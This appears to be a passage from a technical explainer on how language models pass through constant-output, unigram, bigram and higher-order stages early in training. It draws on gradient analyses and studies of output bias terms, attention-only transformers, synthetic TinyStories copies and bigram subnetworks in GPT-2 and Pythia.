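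Context may also have some influence during the unigram phase. In the regression, the weight of similarity in meaning rose at the same time as the unigram weight, which fits Choshen and colleagues' finding that models early in training resemble one that ignores word order. Even 2% of unexplained variation could include an effect of context. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 bits, 2% of their variance corresponds to typical deviations of 0.42 bits, or a factor of 1.3 in probability.

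### What the shared pattern rules out

The sequence appears in transformers, a state-space model and recurrent networks, so it requires neither attention nor recurrence. It also doesn't depend on a particular corpus, model size or set of initial random weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-token prediction task may be the largest factor, and perhaps the decisive one.

However, they did not vary the task, and all their models start from random weights, use residual connections and normalisation layers, and multiply a final vector by output weights to get scores. The models also all learned from English web text, in which a few tokens are extremely common. One or more of these shared features could contribute to the early phase.

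Testing the role of architecture requires models that lack one of the shared features and text with unequal token frequencies. If the frequencies are equal, an untrained model already starts near the OCS, as it does with balanced image classes.

### Constant outputs without an output bias term

The standard implementations of GPT-2, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV have no bias term in the output layer, though BERT's does. Chang and Bergen's GPT-2 result is especially informative because a model of this design approached the unigram distribution without the parameter that could store it most directly.

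Such a model computes the score of token k as wₖ·h, where h is the final hidden vector and wₖ is the token's output weights. Let h̄ be the average of h over all contexts. The average score is then wₖ·h̄. If h stays close to h̄ and the weights satisfy

wₖ·h̄ = ln qₖ + constant,

where qₖ is the token's frequency, the model outputs the unigram distribution in every context. One shared direction is enough for a vocabulary of any size, because each token has its own output weights and can have its own value along that direction.

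The output weights need to change very little to match the word frequencies. Suppose h̄ has length 16 (squared length 256), as in the earlier estimate for translation models. In the four-token language, the scores of "the" and "fox" must differ by ln 4 = 1.39, so their output weights need to differ by only 1.39/16 = 0.087 along h̄.

If h̄ were zero, however, the only constant output that a model without an output bias term could produce would be the uniform guess. Such a model therefore needs another source of a common signal, such as a bias term in an earlier layer.

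*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that a bias vector in the final part of BERT and GPT-2 points along a direction that encodes word frequency in the space of output weights. The vector acts before multiplication by those weights, so it is an input bias term in the sense used for linear networks. Adjusting its influence made the generated text more varied without making it worse.

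That result concerns trained models, as does most of the evidence from *The Direction of Ignorance* for a single frequency direction. An input bias term cannot be the only source, because Mamba's final normalisation layer normally has no bias term, yet its predictions followed word frequency early in training, as the other models' did. A direct test would subtract h̄ from the final hidden vectors at an early checkpoint. If the shared direction carries the unigram distribution, the predictions should return to nearly uniform.

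### Why longer contexts take longer

Part of the order follows from how often each context occurs. Consider a simple model that gives token k a general score bₖ plus a correction Bₖⱼ when the current token is j. Let gⱼ be the share of positions where the current token is j. Gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss gives

dbₖ/dt = qₖ − p̄ₖ and dBₖⱼ/dt = gⱼ(P(k|j) − p(k|j)),

where p̄ₖ is the model's average probability for token k, P(k|j) is the true probability of k after j, and p(k|j) is the model's.

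Every position in the text trains the general scores, but only the positions after token j train the corrections for j. If the most common token makes up 5% of the text, the corrections for any token change at most one twentieth as fast as the general scores for errors of the same size. Corrections for pairs of preceding tokens would change even more slowly, because a pair can't occur more often than either of its tokens.

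The preference for frequent patterns that Biderman and colleagues suggested would therefore produce the n-gram order in text. The gaps are probably smaller in real networks than in the simple model, because real networks share parameters between contexts, so training on one context also helps with others. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, reduces the gaps further by evening out the step sizes.

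### Shorter n-grams as resting points

The frequency of contexts explains differences in learning speed, but not why the loss sometimes stays almost flat between stages. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) traces these plateaus to points where the gradient is nearly zero.

They write the gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter θ as the average, over all sequences x, of

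Σₖ (p_θ(k|x) − P(k|x)) ∂ ln p_θ(k|x)/∂θ.

The first factor is the error in the probability of token k, and the second measures how the parameter affects that probability. If the second factor depends only on the last few tokens, errors that depend on earlier tokens average out. The gradient is therefore zero if the model makes the best possible prediction from those last few tokens.

In the four-token language, a model at the OCS always gives "the" a probability of ½. This is ½ too high after "the" and ½ too low after an animal. Each case makes up half of the text, so a parameter that affects the output equally in both cases has a gradient of zero. A parameter that affects them differently can still have a non-zero gradient. Training stops exactly at the OCS only if changing a single parameter can't make the output depend on context, for example because two successive layers of weights are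 both zero.

Varre and colleagues apply the argument to a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each attention head in the first layer can attend to the token a fixed number of positions back. The second layer finds earlier places in the sequence with the same recent history and averages the tokens that followed. If the heads that attend further back output zero, the model becomes a shorter n-gram predictor. They prove that the gradient at these parameter values approaches zero as the sequences become longer and the attention becomes sharper.

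The test used sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, in which each token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. During a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram predictor. One head then shifted to the token two positions back, and the loss fell again.

In this experiment, the OCS comes before the unigram stage. The five tokens were equally common across all sequences, so the OCS is a uniform prediction, which is where training of this kind begins. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate token frequencies by counting within the current sequence. Its unigram predictions therefore depended on the input, unlike the OCS.

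The theory identifies points where training could slow down but doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches them. These points are exactly stationary only for infinitely long sequences.

### Interactions between more tokens

An n-gram uses neighbouring tokens, but a model can also combine tokens that are far apart. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) orders the structure of text by how many tokens interact at once, however far apart they are. This is similar to ordering image statistics by their moments.

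To test the order, they built synthetic copies of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each copy came from a special transformer with fixed attention patterns and a squaring function between its layers. With n layers, such a network can represent interactions of up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, so two, four and six layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33. The researchers then trained a BERT-style model on the real stories and tested it on the copies:

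| Largest interaction in the copy | Test loss during training |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | Little change after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | Little change after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model showed the same order, with the loss on the low-order copies levelling off within 500 steps.

These experiments are consistent with an early OCS phase before the model learns its first interactions. The BERT-style model's loss plateaued for about 5,000 steps, and the curves for the different copies of the stories coincided until about step 6,000. If the copies keep the token frequencies of the original, a model that predicted only those frequencies would have the same loss on all of them. But Rende and colleagues did not compare the model's predictions with the unigram distribution, and even the simplest copy contained interactions of three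 tokens.

A separate experiment followed the stages inside a three-layer network, using artificial data with interactions among four tokens. The loss paused first at the level of the best two-token model, then at that of the best three-token model. The last layer changed first, then the middle layer, then the first layer. A calculation for two layers suggests that this order arises because the first layer's effect on the output passes through the second layer. If all weights start at zero, the first layer's gradient is therefore also zero, but the second layer can learn immediately because a skip connection gives it direct access to the input.

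### Bigram predictions inside trained models

During training, a language model's outputs move away from bigram predictions, but the model keeps parameters that can produce them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest set of parameters in a model that could reproduce bigram predictions with all the others set to zero. The search excluded the token embeddings and output weights, which every subnetwork kept, and the normalisation layers.

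In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, about 10 million parameters were enough to approximate a bigram model, regardless of model size. In the largest Pythia model tested, using only 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings produced per-token losses that correlated at 0.959 with a bigram model's losses. Most of these parameters were in the first block of fully connected layers. In the complete models, the first layer also turned the internal vectors sharply away from the current token and towards the next one.

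The subnetworks matched bigram predictions best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had been closest to those predictions. They then became less compact. With 500,000 parameters, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model reuses some of these parameters for more complex predictions.

The search also found subnetworks in the first block of untrained models, although these matched bigram predictions less well. Chang and Bergen suggest that the transformer architecture and the next-token loss may together favour the first block. But the search selects parameters by how well they reproduce bigram predictions, so it can assemble a rough bigram predictor from random weights. The result shows where a transformer can easily hold bigram information, but not that an untrained model already uses it.

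Removing the bigram subnetwork from trained models severely damaged their predictions, while removing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. Without the subnetwork, the models generated text that repeated a single frequent token. A model at the OCS would do the same if it always chose the most probable token, because that token is the same in every context.
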